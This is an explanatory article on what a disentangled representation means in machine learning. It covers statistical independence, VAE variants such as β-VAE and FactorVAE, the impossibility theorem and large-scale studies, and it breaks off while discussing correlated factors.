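# What "disentangled representation" means: statistical independence, equivariance and human-judged factors

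## Factors of variation and the codes meant to separate them

A disentangled representation is an encoding of data in which each way the data can vary has its own part of the code. The idea comes from representation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model, usually a neural network, learns to turn raw inputs such as images into shorter lists of numbers that later programs can use. In photographs of faces, for example, the person's identity and expression both affect most of the pixels, so no single pixel represents either one. A disentangled code would store identity and expression in separate parts, so a program that needs only the expression could ignore the rest.

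Researchers agree that a disentangled code should separate the factors of variation, but not on what "separate" requires. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues reported in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that the field had no widely accepted formal definition of disentanglement. Almudévar and Ortega reported the same in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024).

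### From factors to observations to codes

Most work on disentanglement starts from the same account of how data arise. A *factor of variation* is one respect in which data can differ, such as an object's position or colour. Some process draws a value for every factor, and a *mixing function* turns those values into an observation, such as an image. A learned *encoder* then turns the observation into a *code*, a list of numbers called coordinates. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, write z for the factors, x = g(z) for the observation and c = r(x) for the code. Other authors make the mixing step random, so the same factor values can produce slightly different images. In unsupervised learning, the learner receives only the observations, not the factors or the mixing function.

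*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple scene as an example. A single object on a grid can step left, right, up or down, and its colour can step along a circular scale of hues. The grid wraps around, so an object that steps off the top edge reappears at the bottom. With ten columns, ten rows and ten hues, each numbered from 0 to 9, the scene has 1,000 possible states.

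A colour picture of this scene, 64 pixels on a side, contains 12,288 numbers. A given pixel turns red only when the object is in the right column and row and has the red hue, so each pixel the object can cover depends on all three factors. Researchers call such a description *entangled*. An encoder that returned column, row and hue would turn one of these pictures into, say, (3, 7, 2). Moving the object one step to the right would change only the first number, giving (4, 7, 2).

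### Keeping every factor, or discarding some

The goal of separating factors of variation predates the term "disentangled representation". Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, wanted networks to learn *factorial codes*, an idea he took from Barlow and colleagues. In a factorial code, the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its code symbols. Schmidhuber set out three criteria for the binary case: each symbol should be 0 or 1, the input should be recoverable from the code, and no symbol should depend on the others. To make the symbols independent, he paired each unit with a predictor that learns to predict the unit's output from the outputs of all the other units. The predictors learn to predict accurately while the units learn to be unpredictable, which pushes each unit to represent some aspect of the input that the others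 carry no information about.

He illustrated this with images of several objects whose positions are independent of one another. Neighbouring pixels of one object switch on and off together, so a factorial code would use one symbol for each object's position rather than separate symbols for those pixels. The criterion is purely statistical and concerns only the code.

By 2012 researchers had shifted their emphasis to the causes behind the data. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) used the example of faces, where a person's identity may dominate the image but is irrelevant to recognising expressions. Features that suppress identity would work for that task but be useless for recognising people, so the paper aimed for a code that would suit either task. In their review *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) made the argument more generally.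 *Invariant* features are designed not to respond to some kind of change, so they lose information about it, and designers can seldom tell in advance which information later tasks will require. Bengio and his colleagues therefore recommended disentangling as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical. If some information had to be discarded, they proposed first dropping the directions of variation least represented in the training data.

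On the grid, an encoder built only to recognise the object could return the same code for all 1,000 pictures. That code is perfectly invariant but does not show where the object is. The code (column, row, hue) also has invariance, but in its individual parts. Its hue coordinate, for example, does not change when the object moves, while the code as a whole loses no information.

Not all researchers use "disentangling" to mean separating factors while keeping them. Higgins and colleagues note that in one line of vision research it means isolating *nuisances*, the variation irrelevant to a task, in order to discard them, and they say they use the word differently. Almudévar and Ortega combine the two ideas by requiring that each factor have its own part of the code and that nuisances not affect those parts. In their example of describing pictures of fruit, the factors are the fruit's type, colour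 and size, and the nuisances are the background colour and the shadows.

How much harm it does to discard information depends on what the code is for. Higgins, Racanière and Rezende (2022), in *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence*, accept that it does little harm in a system trained for a few fixed tasks, but object that it limits reuse. A code that collapses every robot of one class into a single point makes classification easy, but it can't be used to sort those robots by arm shape. Unsupervised learning also usually begins without a task, and without one there is no basis for deciding which kinds of variation are factors and which are nuisances.

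### Variational autoencoders

When Locatello and colleagues surveyed the methods in 2018, most of the leading ones were versions of the *variational autoencoder*, which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). An ordinary autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from that code. *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) explains that if the code were not short, the pair could simply learn to copy its input.

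The variational version adds noise and a price. For each coordinate the encoder returns a mean μ and a spread σ instead of a single number, and the decoder receives a random draw, μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise. Training also charges the encoder for straying from a fixed reference distribution, the *prior*, which in the usual case makes all coordinates independent standard normal variables. With c for the code, training maximises

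E[log p(x|c)] − KL(q(c|x) ‖ p(c)).

The left-hand term rewards accurate reconstruction. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image, q(c|x), is from the prior p(c). In the Gaussian case, each coordinate adds a penalty of ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). The penalty is zero if a coordinate returns μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, but the coordinate then carries no information about the image. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the penalty is about 3.8, so the objective improves only if the reconstruction term improves by more than that. After training, researchers usually take the means as the code.

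This objective does not refer to the factors. Researchers hoped that pressure towards a prior with independent coordinates would also align the coordinates with the factors, and Locatello and colleagues describe the main variants as different ways of increasing that pressure. Higgins and colleagues trained one variant on pictures of the grid scene, with shades of grey in place of hues, and obtained three coordinates that approximately tracked horizontal position, vertical position and shade. Each coordinate ran along a line rather than a circle, so the code lost the world's wrap-around.

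### Datasets with a known list of factors

Checking a code against the factors requires knowing the factors, so researchers generate test images from a list of factor values, called the *ground-truth factors*. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) shows white shapes on a black background, with three shapes (square, ellipse, heart), six sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Every combination occurs exactly once, which makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. The official list includes colour as a sixth factor, but its only value is white. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018), usually called Shapes3D, does the same for a coloured three-dimensional scene. It has ten hues each for floor, wall and object, eight sizes, four shapes and fifteen orientations, which makes 480,000 images.

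Because every combination of factors appears once in dSprites, the factors are statistically independent, so knowing that a sprite is a heart doesn't help predict its position. In photographs, shape and colour carry information about each other because, as Almudévar and Ortega point out, bananas are mostly yellow and strawberries almost never are. Whoever wrote the rendering program also chose which factors to list. dSprites records horizontal and vertical position, but it could have recorded distance and direction from the centre without changing the images.

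The strict definition often applies only to toy datasets with predefined factors, according to *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025). *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) acknowledges that its method, like most earlier ones, assumes the target factors are known in advance.

### Two readings of one slogan

Even with an agreed list of factors, "one coordinate, one factor" can mean either that changing one coordinate of the code changes only one factor, or that changing one factor changes only one coordinate. Almudévar and Ortega draw this distinction and attribute the first reading to the review by Bengio and colleagues, although that review's section on disentangling states a goal and gives no rule about coordinates. Locatello and colleagues adopt the second reading.

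The code (column, row, hue) satisfies both conditions, but some codes satisfy only one. Suppose the cells of the grid are numbered from 0 to 99, row by row, and the code is (cell number, hue). A step in any direction changes only the cell number. But changing the cell number from 9 to 10 changes two factors, because the object moves from column 9 of row 0 to column 0 of row 1. The code (column, row, sin θ, cos θ), where θ is hue treated as an angle, fails in the opposite way. Each coordinate depends on one factor, but a change of hue generally changes two coordinates.

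| Code for the grid scene | Changing one coordinate changes one factor | Changing one factor changes one coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| column, row, hue | yes | yes |
| cell number, hue | no | yes |
| column, row, sin θ, cos θ | yes | no |
| column + row, column − row, hue | no | no |

Two 2018 papers independently split the idea of disentanglement into separate properties, one by Eastwood and Williams and the other, *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, by Ridgeway and Mozer. *Modularity* means that each part of the code carries at most one factor. *Completeness*, or compactness, means that only one part of the code carries any given factor. *Explicitness* means that a simple readout, such as a linear one, recovers the factors from the code. Eastwood and Williams used "disentanglement" to mean modularity alone, which often causes confusion.

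Ridgeway and Mozer wanted to leave completeness out of the definition, partly because some factors are better represented by more than one number. For example, an object turned by 359° looks almost the same as one turned by 1°. The two angles are far apart as single numbers but close together as pairs (sin θ, cos θ). Ridgeway and Mozer also argued that requiring the smallest possible code can leave training stuck in poor solutions. The same problem with angles arises for every factor in the grid scene, since columns, rows and hues all wrap around. If a "part" of the code can span several coordinates, as Higgins and colleagues allow, the sine and cosine of the hue form one part and the code is complete.

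Definitions of explicitness also vary. An early formulation, in *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), required that a simple transformation be able to recover the factors, ideally using only a few elements of the code. Almudévar and Ortega require only that the information be present, however hard it is to extract. Eastwood and colleagues distinguish *informativeness*, which is how much a sufficiently powerful readout can recover, from explicitness, which is how little power the readout needs. Raw pixels are informative but far from explicit. The last code in the table is highly explicit, because half the sum of its first two coordinates is the column and half their difference is the row, but it fails on both readings. Eastwood and colleagues use a thorough linear mixture of this kind to show that a perfectly readable code can get the worst possible modularity score.

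*Identifiability* is a property of the learning problem, not of any one code. It means that the data and assumptions together determine the learned factors uniquely, up to harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling. A learner that returned (hue, −row, 2 × column) would therefore have found the factors. If the data and assumptions also allowed the diagonal code in the table, the factors would not be identifiable, and a learner that returned the right code would have found it by chance.

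### What the definitions have to settle

The cell-number code fails modularity if the factors are listed as "column, row, hue" but passes if they are listed as "position, hue", even though the pictures are the same. Formal definitions still depend on the list of factors. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) takes the source factors as given. Its definition requires that varying one learned factor change the decoded image exactly as varying the matching source factors would, and it allows several source factors to share one learned component. The choice of factors therefore has to come from outside the code. It could come from the maker of the dataset, the people who look at the images, the tasks that will use the code, or the structure of the data itself.

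*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) argues that unsupervised disentanglement makes sense only if the factors can be defined without human judgement. Many earlier authors thought statistical independence supplied such a definition. The 2026 paper replaces independence with a condition on how the factors act on the image, and allows the factors to be dependent. The shape and colour of bananas tend to go together, but few people would merge them into one factor, which is a reason to take dependent factors seriously. Whether the parts of a code must be independent is therefore open to dispute.

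Higgins and colleagues focus instead on transformations and require a code to be *equivariant*, meaning that each change in the world has a matching change in the code. Equivariance alone doesn't ensure separation, because the diagonal code in the table is also equivariant but spreads each step of the object over two coordinates. A definition based on equivariance must therefore also specify what separation requires and which transformations should each have their own part of the code.

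## Disentangling as statistical independence

The oldest formal criterion for a disentangled code looks only at how the code is distributed over the data. If c is a code with n coordinates, the criterion requires the joint distribution to factorise:

p(c) = p(c₁) p(c₂) … p(cₙ).

Many papers use z for the code and write the independence condition as p(z) = p(z₁) p(z₂) … p(zₙ). A code that meets this condition is factorial in Schmidhuber's sense, and a learner can look for one from images alone.

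Suppose all 1,000 states of the grid scene are equally likely. The code (column, row, hue) passes the independence test because every triple has probability 1/1000 = 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10. The diagonal code (column + row, column − row, hue) fails because when column + row is 0, the object must be in the corner cell, so column − row is also 0. The code that stores hue as sin θ and cos θ also fails if each coordinate counts separately, because sin²θ + cos²θ = 1. The code (cell number, hue) passes, even though its first coordinate combines two factors, column and row.

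### Linear independent component analysis

The appeal of independence comes largely from *independent component analysis* (ICA), a method for separating mixed signals, such as the voices of several speakers recorded by several microphones. In the linear version, the observation is x = Az, where z holds independent sources and A is an unknown invertible matrix. The analyst looks for a matrix that turns x back into independent components. Comon proved in 1994 that these components are the original sources, up to order and scale, if at most one source is Gaussian. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes the proof as a great advance on classical factor analysis, which could not distinguish the true factors from rotated versions of them.

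The diagonal code shows why the theorem holds in the non-Gaussian case. Column and row are uniformly distributed, and mixing them linearly makes the results dependent, so a search for independent components would reject the mixture. With independent Gaussian sources, some linear mixtures are also independent, so the search can't rule them out. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that non-Gaussianity makes the linear model identifiable.

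Images are not linear mixtures of their factors, but researchers working with neural networks kept the independence criterion. Kim and Mnih (2018) justify it in *Disentangling by Factorising* by arguing that if the factors vary independently and each coordinate of the code corresponds to exactly one factor, then the coordinates must be independent. The argument is valid, but it shows only that a disentangled code will be independent. Training a network to produce independent coordinates relies on the converse, that an independent code will be disentangled.

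### The β-VAE

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, changed the variational autoencoder by multiplying its penalty by a constant β:

E[log p(x|c)] − β · KL(q(c|x) ‖ p(c)).

They derived this from the problem of reconstructing the images as well as possible while keeping the divergence from the prior below some limit. The constant β is the multiplier that enforces the limit, and β = 1 gives the ordinary variational autoencoder. A coordinate with mean 2 and spread 0.1 adds about 3.8 to the loss at β = 1 and about 19 at β = 5. A larger β therefore makes the encoder transmit less and pulls it more strongly towards the prior's independent coordinates.

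The best value of β varied between datasets. Higgins and colleagues used 5 for images of chairs, 20 for synthetic faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities. On the celebrity photographs, the ordinary autoencoder mixed the direction of the head with emotion, glasses and gender, while the β-VAE encoded head direction in a separate coordinate. The β-VAE's reconstructions were poorer, because a code with less capacity loses fine detail.

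The same paper warned that independent coordinates are not necessarily disentangled, because principal component analysis and ICA produce components that are independent but generally don't line up with the factors that generated the data. It therefore measured success by testing whether a simple classifier could tell from the code which factor had been held fixed, rather than by the correlation between coordinates.

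### Three parts of the penalty, and total correlation

A larger β does several things at once. To separate them, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, averaged the penalty over the whole dataset. They wrote q(c) for the *aggregated posterior*, the distribution of codes that results from picking an image at random and then sampling a code for it. The average penalty then splits exactly into

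I(x; c) + KL(q(c) ‖ q(c₁) q(c₂) … q(cₙ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(cⱼ) ‖ p(cⱼ)).

I(x; c) is the *mutual information* between image and code, or how much a sampled code reveals about which image produced it. The middle term, the *total correlation*, compares the joint distribution of the coordinates with the one they would have if they were independent but each kept its own distribution. It is zero exactly when the code is factorial. For two Gaussian coordinates with correlation ρ, it equals −½ log(1 − ρ²), which is about 0.51 when ρ = 0.8. Chen and colleagues call the name unfortunate, because the quantity measures every kind of dependence, not only correlation. The remaining sum, the *dimension-wise KL*, adds up how far each coordinate's distribution is from its prior.

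Chen and colleagues argued that the β-VAE worked because it penalized the total correlation. Their *β-TCVAE* multiplies only that term by β and leaves the other two at their usual weight. Kim and Mnih independently reached an equivalent objective, *FactorVAE*, which subtracts an extra γ times the total correlation from the ordinary variational autoencoder's objective.

| Objective | Weight on mutual information | Weight on total correlation | Weight on dimension-wise KL |
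|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| β-VAE | β | β | β |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 |

The two methods differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which is hard to compute because q(c) depends on every image in the dataset. The β-TCVAE applies a weighted formula to each small batch of images, which takes little computation but gives a biased estimate. FactorVAE trains a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones. A shuffled code takes its first coordinate from one image's code, its second from another's, and so on, which destroys any dependence between coordinates. If D(c) is the discriminator's probability that c is a real code, the average of log[D(c)/(1 − D(c))] over real codes estimates the total correlation. FactorVAE trains the encoder to keep this estimate small.

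Kim and Mnih considered the β-VAE's extra penalty on mutual information unnecessary and undesirable, since it removes information about the image. They reported that their model disentangled better than the β-VAE at the same reconstruction quality. When Chen and colleagues removed the mutual-information penalty from their objective, performance did not change significantly. According to *Disentangling Granularity* (2025), researchers still have not settled how this penalty affects disentanglement. The paper also splits the total correlation further, into dependence within groups of coordinates and dependence between groups.

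Chen and colleagues also found that, among models trained with their method on dSprites and on synthetic faces, those with lower total correlation had higher disentanglement scores. This is evidence for a link within one family of models, on data whose factors were independent by construction. Kim and Mnih pointed out that low total correlation is not enough, because an encoder that ignores the image and returns random draws from the prior has a total correlation of zero but produces a code with no information about the image. They therefore compared models at equal reconstruction error. But a code can keep all the information, have a total correlation of zero and still mix the factors.

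### Independent codes that mix every factor

Let c₁ and c₂ be independent standard Gaussian coordinates that record, say, an object's position and its brightness. Turn the axes by 45 degrees, with one sign flipped, to get a new code:

a = (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and b = (c₁ − c₂)/√2.

The new coordinates each have variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so a and b are independent standard Gaussians, just like c₁ and c₂, and no test of independence can distinguish the two codes. Yet a change in position changes both a and b, and so does a change in brightness. The mixing loses no information, because c₁ = (a + b)/√2 and c₂ = (a − b)/√2, so a decoder could undo it and draw the same images.

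Linear ICA avoids the problem by excluding Gaussian sources. This does not work for a flexible neural network, which can first transform other continuous distributions into Gaussian ones. Suppose two factors are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Applying the inverse of the normal distribution function to each factor makes it Gaussian. The network can then mix the pair as above and apply the normal distribution function to each result, which makes it uniform again. Over these three steps, the factor values (0.5, 0.5) become (0, 0), then (0, 0), then (0.5, 0.5). The values (0.9, 0.5) become (1.28, 0), then (0.91, 0.91), then about (0.82, 0.82). Changing only the first factor has changed both coordinates of the code, even though the two coordinates are still independent and uniform over the whole dataset.

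An even simpler version for the grid scene encodes each state as the last digits of three sums: column + row + hue, column + 2 × row + hue, and column + row + 2 × hue. The state (3, 7, 2) becomes (2, 9, 4), and one step to the right makes it (3, 0, 5), so all three coordinates change. The code is reversible: modulo 10, the second digit minus the first gives the row, the third minus the first gives the hue, and the first minus the row and hue gives the column. Since the 1,000 equally likely states map one-to-one onto the 1,000 triples of digits, the three digits are independent, which makes the code perfectly factorial even though it is completely entangled.

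Nearly two decades before the β-VAE, Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999) showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that if nothing restricts the mixing function, there are always infinitely many ways to turn the observations into independent components. They also showed how to construct families of these transformations.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues turned this result into a theorem about disentanglement. It assumes at least two factors whose joint distribution has a density, and it assumes that this density factorises, p(z) = p(z₁) … p(z_d), so that the factors are independent. It concludes that there are infinitely many reversible functions f, from the space of factor values to itself, with two properties:

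- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Every coordinate of f(z) responds to every factor. In symbols, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every point.

The proof uses the same steps as the example with uniform factors. It transforms each factor into a standard Gaussian, applies an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries, and then reverses the first transformation. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects, so it leaves a standard Gaussian distribution unchanged. There are infinitely many such matrices, so there are infinitely many functions f.

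Suppose one model of the world generates images from the factors z, and another starts from f(z), undoes f, and then generates images in the same way. Both produce the same distribution of images, so the true model cannot be determined from images alone. Yet an encoder that separates the factors z will mix the factors f(z). Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without *inductive biases*, meaning built-in preferences for some solutions over others, on both the learning method and the data. The method must favour certain codes, and those codes must be the right ones for the data.

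The theorem rules out identifying the factors from independence alone, however much data a learner has, but it is narrower than its reputation suggests. It covers arbitrary ways of generating images from factors, so it does not show that a particular method must fail on a particular kind of image. The paper states this limit and notes that real data may have structure a method can exploit. The theorem also covers only independent factors, though the paper predicts a similar result for dependent ones.

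### What 14,000 trained models showed

Locatello and colleagues ran experiments to test whether the methods of the time had suitable biases. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets for their original study, and more than 14,000 on eight datasets for the extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020). The study tested only small autoencoders, but it changed how researchers in the field saw their own results.

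The experiment used six methods, six penalty strengths for each method, and 50 random seeds for each setting, on every dataset. A random seed determines the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting weights. Across eight datasets, this makes 6 × 6 × 50 × 8 = 14,400 models. The methods were β-VAE, β-TCVAE, FactorVAE, AnnealedVAE, DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II. AnnealedVAE gradually raises the amount of information the code may carry. DIP-VAE-I penalises covariance between the coordinates' means, and DIP-VAE-II penalises covariance between their sampled values. Every model had the same network architecture and ten coordinates. The data included dSprites, three altered versions of it, Shapes3D, and pictures of a robotic arm.

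No method was consistently best, and the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the other 41%. In many cases, a lucky run with a poor setting scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one.

Variation between runs would matter less if a user could recognise the good ones. Without labels, the user could look only at quantities such as reconstruction error or total correlation, and Locatello and colleagues found no clear relation between these and the disentanglement scores. They also chose the method and penalty strength by their score in one experiment and used them in another with a new seed. With the same dataset and score, this choice did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 81.9% of trials. The figure fell to 59.6% on a different dataset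 and to 52.7%, barely above chance, when both the dataset and the score were different.

The scores did not always rank models the same way. Locatello and colleagues compared two Shapes3D models that looked about equally disentangled. The first scored higher than the second (0.66 to 0.33) on whether one coordinate holds most of the information about each factor, but lower (0.77 to 0.94) on modularity. Whether the study counts a model as more or less disentangled therefore depends partly on how the score defines disentanglement.

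#### Sampled codes and mean codes

The study also checked whether the methods achieved independence. The penalties act on sampled codes, which include the encoder's noise, but researchers normally use the means as the code. For the β-VAE and the β-TCVAE, a stronger penalty made the sampled coordinates less dependent but the means more dependent. FactorVAE showed a milder version of this pattern. DIP-VAE-I did not show it, because its penalty acts directly on the means.

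Noise can hide dependence. Suppose two coordinates have means with variance 0.1 and correlation 0.9, and the encoder adds independent noise with variance 0.9 to each. The sampled coordinates then have variance 1 and a correlation of only 0.09. Their total correlation is about 0.004, compared with about 0.83 for the means, so a training penalty on the samples would have almost no dependence to reduce.

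Most of the codes the study scored did not satisfy the independence criterion, so their poor scores are not direct evidence against it. DIP-VAE-I offers a better test because its means were nearly uncorrelated. It scored about the same as the other methods on all but one measure, where it did worse. This test is still incomplete, because Locatello and colleagues estimated total correlation by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the codes, which detects correlation but can miss other kinds of dependence.

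#### Benefit for later tasks

Researchers had argued that a program would need fewer examples to learn from a disentangled code. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier to predict the factors from each code, using between 10 and 10,000 labelled examples. Higher disentanglement scores mostly correlated with higher accuracy on the versions of dSprites and, to some degree, on Shapes3D, but the correlation was weak or absent on other datasets. Some scores may also partly measure how much information a code contains, which would produce the correlation even if separating the factors gave no benefit.

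To test whether disentangled codes reduce the number of examples needed, they divided each code's accuracy with 100 examples by its accuracy with 10,000. A code that makes learning easier should lose less accuracy when examples are scarce, giving a higher ratio. Better-disentangled codes did not reliably have higher ratios, although two of the disentanglement scores were associated with higher ratios on Shapes3D for one kind of classifier. Lower total correlation did not reliably improve accuracy either. They urged caution about these negative results because few of their models were well disentangled and predicting the factors is only one possible use of a code. They also cited work on abstract visual reasoning in which disentanglement did reduce the number of examples needed.

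### Why variational autoencoders often succeed anyway

Variational autoencoders often find factors such as position, size or head direction, even though independence can't distinguish a code from its rotations and so should leave them with an arbitrary mixture. Several researchers have traced this to the encoder's *diagonal* covariance matrix, which designers originally adopted to save computation. A diagonal covariance means that the encoder returns a separate spread for each coordinate, so its noise is independent from one coordinate to the next.

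Suppose an image depends linearly on c₁ and c₂. A unit change in c₁ shifts the image by 3 units in one direction, a unit change in c₂ shifts it by 1 unit in a perpendicular direction, and the image carries noise with variance 1. Given the image, c₁ has variance 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 and c₂ has variance 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The two uncertainties are independent, so a diagonal encoder can represent them exactly.

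If the model instead uses the rotated code (a, b), with a decoder that undoes the rotation, it fits the images exactly as well as before. But the uncertainties about a and b now have a correlation of −2/3, because overestimating a while underestimating b barely changes the image. The diagonal encoder can't represent that correlation. Its best approximation lowers the training objective by ½ log 1.8, or about 0.29 per image, so training favours the unrotated code. This preference disappears if both coordinates shift the image by the same amount, because every rotation then leaves the uncertainties independent.

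*Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2026) extends this account to nonlinear decoders and uses it to define disentanglement. The *pushforward* is the distribution of images produced by drawing a code from the prior and running the decoder. Allen calls a model disentangled if the density of this distribution factorises into one-dimensional densities, each belonging to the path an image follows when one coordinate of the code changes and the rest stay fixed. Positions along the different paths must be statistically independent. The definition therefore requires independence along particular directions in the space of images, as well as in the code.

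Allen proves that a smooth decoder with an independent prior meets this definition if and only if it satisfies two conditions almost everywhere:

- Small changes in different coordinates move the image in perpendicular directions.
- The speed at which a coordinate moves the image depends on that coordinate alone.

Polar coordinates show the difference between them. Changing a point's distance from the centre moves it along the radius, and changing its angle moves it perpendicular to the radius. But the same change of angle moves the point further when it is far from the centre, so the angle's speed, meaning how far the point moves per unit change of angle, depends on the distance. The density at a point is the product of each coordinate's prior density divided by its speed, so the factor for the angle would also depend on the distance.

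The connection to variational autoencoders is an equation for the encoder's best covariance matrix Σ:

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βσ²) · E[JᵀJ − (x − d(c))ᵀH].

J contains the first derivatives of the decoder d, and H contains its second derivatives. σ² is the variance of the image noise, and E averages over the codes the encoder might sample for the image x. If Σ has to be diagonal, training pushes the right-hand side towards being diagonal too. JᵀJ is diagonal exactly when changing different coordinates moves the image in perpendicular directions. If the part with second derivatives is also diagonal, the condition on speeds holds approximately.

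The pressure toward disentangling is indirect, which may explain why results vary so much from run to run. The equation constrains only an average, and only for codes near those the encoder produces, and two unwanted terms could cancel without either being zero. A larger β widens the encoder's distributions, so the constraint applies over more of the code space. This offers an explanation for the β-VAE's success that doesn't rely on total correlation.

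Allen tested the account on dSprites by comparing ordinary models with models whose encoders could represent correlated noise. Disentanglement and the diagonality of the derivatives both broadly rose with β in the ordinary models, but showed no clear trend in the models with unrestricted noise. Each result averages only five runs, compared with the 50 seeds that Locatello and colleagues used, but the comparison isolates the effect of restricting the encoder's noise, which is central to the theory.

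None of this contradicts the impossibility theorem. Rotating a decoder that satisfies the two conditions generally breaks the first, so the conditions exclude the alternative models on which the theorem relies. Allen shows that if the true process and the learned decoder both satisfy the conditions and produce the same distribution of images, the learned coordinates match the true ones up to order and sign. The result requires a Gaussian prior and a further assumption that excludes ties such as that between equally strong coordinates. These are inductive biases of the kind the theorem requires, one on the method and one on the data. It is not known whether real images satisfy the bias on the data.

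The account also changes which factors count as the true ones. In the linear example, suppose the dataset's maker had listed a and b as the factors, perhaps because people find them natural. The images would be the same, and the autoencoder would still return c₁ and c₂. Each would be a mixture of a and b, so the code would be entangled when judged against the dataset's list. Allen regards the original choice of axes as irrelevant because it can't be recovered from the distribution of images. The account relies heavily on the directions being perpendicular, the same requirement that *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* uses instead of independence.

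If the factors in the data are dependent, a code that recorded each of them faithfully would also have dependent coordinates, and a penalty on total correlation would count against it. Kim and Mnih acknowledged that their definition does not allow for correlated factors and suits synthetic data better than most realistic data.

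## Separating factors that are correlated

When the factors in a dataset are correlated, a code can separate them perfectly and still fail a test of independence. Suppose a pile of fruit is mostly yellow bananas and red strawberries, where c₁ is 1 if a fruit is a banana and c₂ is 1 if it is yellow. The variable d is 1 when c₁ and c₂ differ.

| Fruit | Share of the pile | Code (c₁, c₂) | Code (c₁, d) |
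|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow banana | 0.4 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Green banana | 0.1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Lemon | 0.1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Strawberry | 0.4 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The code (c₁, c₂) gives each factor its own coordinate, so it satisfies both readings of "one coordinate, one factor". But its coordinates are dependent, because 80% of bananas are yellow, compared with only half of all the fruit. Their mutual information is 0.8 log₂(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 log₂(0.1/0.25), or about 0.28 bits.

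The coordinates of (c₁, d) are independent, since d is 1 for 20% of bananas and for 20% of the other fruit. The code also loses no information, because c₂ equals c₁ when d is 0 and differs from it when d is 1. But d depends on both factors, since painting a yellow banana green changes d, and replacing a yellow banana with a lemon changes both d and c₁. Minimising total correlation would favour this code over the one that separates the factors.

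### Why a factorised prior favours mixing

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, proved a general version of this result for models whose fixed prior makes the coordinates independent, as in the usual variational autoencoder. They assume that the true factors are dependent and that a smooth function with a smooth inverse turns their distribution into the prior. They call a code disentangled if this function's matrix of derivatives is diagonal, up to reordering, so that each coordinate depends on only one factor. Under these assumptions, the model can match the data distribution only if its code is entangled (Proposition 1).

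If each coordinate were a reversible function of a single factor, the coordinates would be exactly as dependent as the factors, but under the prior the coordinates are independent. A model with a disentangled code would therefore generate images in the wrong proportions. In the fruit example, the best it could do is produce all four kinds equally often. This lowers the log-likelihood by 0.28 bits per image, which equals the mutual information between the two factors.

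Träuble and colleagues use foot length and body height as their example. Suppose both are standard Gaussian variables, f and h, with a correlation of 0.8. Then (h + f)/√3.6 and (h − f)/√0.4 are independent standard Gaussians, so a code made of them fits the prior perfectly. The first coordinate measures overall size and the second measures how small or large the feet are for the person's height, so changing either factor alone changes both coordinates.

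The impossibility theorem shows that, for independent factors, the disentangled code fits the data only as well as infinitely many entangled ones. With correlated factors it fits strictly worse than the entangled ones, so more data and better optimisation would push a model further away from it. The proposition depends on the fixed prior, however. If the prior could represent the correlation, a model could match the data with either code, and something other than fit would have to favour the disentangled one.

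### The 2021 study of correlated data

The proposition concerns models that match the data exactly, but the results of real training also depend on the network and the penalties. Träuble and colleagues therefore trained 4,260 models on correlated versions of the standard datasets, in the first large-scale study of this kind. They trained 2,880 of these models without supervision, using the same six methods as Locatello and colleagues. The models were small autoencoders of that period, but the experiment still clearly tests what the independence penalties do when their assumption is false.

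Each dataset had one correlated pair of factors. In Shapes3D the pair was object size and viewing angle, object colour and size, or object colour and viewing angle. In dSprites it was orientation and horizontal position, and in MPI3D, a set of pictures of a robotic arm, it was the positions of two joints. The researchers drew the pair with probability proportional to

exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²),

where α puts the two factors on the same scale and a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. If both factors run from 0 to 1, a complete mismatch (one at 0, the other at 1) is about 270,000 times less likely than a match when σ = 0.2, but less than three times less likely when σ = 0.7.

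Each pair of factors was scored on how hard the two were to separate in the code, with higher scores meaning more entanglement.

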